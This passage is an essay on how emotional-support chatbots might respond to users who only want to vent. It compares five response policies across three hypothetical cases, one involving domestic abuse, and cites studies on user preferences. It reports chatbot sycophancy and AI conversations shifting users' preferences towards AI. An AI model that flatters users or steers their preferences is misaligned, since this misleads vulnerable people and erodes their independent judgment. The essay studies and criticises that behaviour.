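A chatbot also influences users when it agrees with them. For *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) interviewed 17 Americans aged 18 to 25. One man had asked a chatbot to judge an argument, accepted its verdict that he was in the wrong, and apologised. When ChatGPT agreed with him, he felt more confident about confronting people and told them they could ask it too. He seems to have given its answers a lot of weight whether or not they favoured him.

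In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Only people who had chosen AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose AI later, whether or not they had wanted it at first. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

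The first result favours deference, because it suggests that people get more from support they have chosen. The others mean that a company can't assume its users' current preferences are entirely independent of its product. Shi and colleagues studied the source of support, not its style, so we don't know whether months of agreement would make people want more agreement.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler make a similar point about cafeterias, in work that Dworkin discusses. The food has to go somewhere, and whatever is at eye level will sell better. Every reply to Maya will likewise make some next step more likely, but some kinds of influence are more acceptable than others. She can tell that a question about the slides is steering her and refuse to answer it. She is less likely to notice when a sympathetic reply treats her theory about Tom as true without saying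 so. Chi and colleagues' ordinary raters often missed this kind of thing.

### What users say they want

People seem to want more from AI support than agreement. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of seven qualities from 1 to 5. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations came first, at 4.46. Respectful pushback scored 4.21, and asking what kind of help the person wants scored 4.07. Warmth came last at 3.99, though participants still thought it mattered. Most of those who had experienced reframing from a chatbot approved of it. Nearly three-quarters of participants had experienced sycophancy, and they rejected it more firmly than any other behaviour.

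But people don't always choose what they say they want. For example, the sycophantic chatbot was the favourite in the blind test by Ibrahim and colleagues. Perhaps few people think of agreement as flattery when they believe they are right. The survey also asked about AI support in general, and someone who values pushback when calm may not want it when angry.

The young adults in Liu and Ishfaq's study said they wanted room to reach their own conclusions. One wanted the chatbot to offer several interpretations or ask a question. Another objected to a chatbot calling something a deal-breaker ("let me decide that"), and a third didn't want it to make the other person "feel like a villain". However, in the conflict scenario they were discussing, the user had come to the chatbot "not to take your side", so participants were unlikely to ask for an ally.

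Users can tell the chatbot what they need, but this takes work, and they have to do it while upset. Before describing her problem, one woman told the chatbot that she found it hard to get space from the situation and that any suggestion to do so would make her feel worse. Another participant used a prompt that somebody else had written. People who can't put their needs into words so easily will get the default the developer chose.

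### Five policies and three cases

A developer could have the chatbot validate the user's anger and stop there, or ask whether the user wants to be heard or helped. The chatbot could also offer another interpretation of the situation once and drop it if the user isn't interested, or explain the evidence on venting. Or the developer could let users choose a default response in advance.

We could test these policies on three hypothetical users who each write, "I just want to vent." Ben's friend replied to everyone in a group chat except him. Maya found out that Tom removed her name from three presentations, and he has admitted it. Claire's husband checks her phone and keeps her bank card, and last night he shoved her because she came home late.

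| Policy | Ben | Maya | Claire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate and stop | Usually enough | Kind, but leaves her without a plan | Leaves her in danger |
| Ask whether to listen or help | A little heavy for the occasion | Works well | Useful, but can't replace a question about safety |
| Offer another reading once | Works well | Insulting, because the facts are clear | Dangerous |
| Explain the evidence on venting | Sounds like a lecture | Useful if she is still going over it next week | Misses the problem |
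| Follow the user's default | Works well | Works if it allows for planning | Must give way to safety |

Only validating the user's anger follows the request most literally, but it is a weak response when the user has announced a plan. People often take a neutral reply as approval, so if Maya mentions the email and the chatbot says only that her anger makes sense, she may think it approves of sending it. One sentence about waiting until morning would fix that without arguing about Tom.

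Asking "Do you want me to listen, or to help you work out what to do?" is the easiest way to find out whether a user just wants to vent or is venting to reach some other goal. Asking every time would soon become tiresome, and the question won't help people who don't know what they want. The model should also respect the answer. If a user says "listen" and gets a reappraisal exercise two messages later, they would have been better off without the question.

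Of the five policies, offering another reading once comes closest to Feinberg's rule. The chatbot could ask Ben whether his friend might have missed his message in a busy chat, and go back to listening if he says he doesn't care. This policy fails Maya because Tom has admitted removing her name, which leaves nothing to reinterpret. If the chatbot suggested he was careless, it would be telling her that her account doesn't count.

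Explaining the evidence treats users as capable of deciding for themselves, and it suits the survey participants who put honesty first. But an honest explanation has to include how mixed the evidence is. Someone shaking with anger won't want to hear it, though someone who asks on the fourth night why she still can't sleep might.

A default answers the charge of paternalism differently, because the user has consented to it beforehand. Maya could choose "Tell me if I might be missing something" on a calm day, and she wouldn't have to explain herself again at eleven at night. If she changes her mind in the middle of a rant, the chatbot should let her. It couldn't hold her to the setting for long anyway. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who steer a chatbot by prompting it and reloading its replies until they get what they want.

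Most people never change their settings, so the company still has to choose a default. The least intrusive one is probably for the model to acknowledge the feeling, then ask one question or, if the facts allow it, offer one other interpretation. It would drop the subject if the user declines. This would serve Ben well. With Maya, the model should ask what she wants to do next.

Claire's case is different because reappraisal could get her hurt. "He was probably stressed" is an excuse she may already have heard from her husband. It could persuade her to make allowances while things get worse, as some of the newlyweds with severe problems seem to have done. Asking him what he meant, which is sensible advice about Tom, might provoke another assault. Telling her to walk out tonight could be dangerous too, because violence can get worse when someone leaves.

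In this case, the chatbot should endorse some of what she says. It can tell her that nobody should shove her, without claiming to know why he did it. It has heard only her side, but doubting a true account would be much worse than believing an exaggerated one. If she has exaggerated, a helpline number she doesn't need would do her almost no harm.

It should ask whether she is safe now and whether her husband can read the conversation, since he checks her phone. It should also ask whether there is anyone she trusts. Varadarajan and colleagues found that people whose chatbots had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional. The survey relied on people's recollections and wasn't about abuse, and the suggestions may not have caused the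 contact. The researchers also warn that a chatbot shouldn't assume a relationship is safe. Claire's sister, for example, might tell Claire's husband instead of helping her.

Pushing Claire too hard could drive her away. When the same survey asked how a chatbot should respond to suicidal thoughts, participants with more signs of risk had a weaker preference for crisis resources or a handover to a human. A fifth of all participants had turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. Claire may have similar fears, so the chatbot should explain what calling a helpline involves and let her decide. If she then wants to keep venting, it should listen. But if she chose "just listen" months ago, when she was complaining about work, that setting shouldn't stop it from asking whether she is safe.
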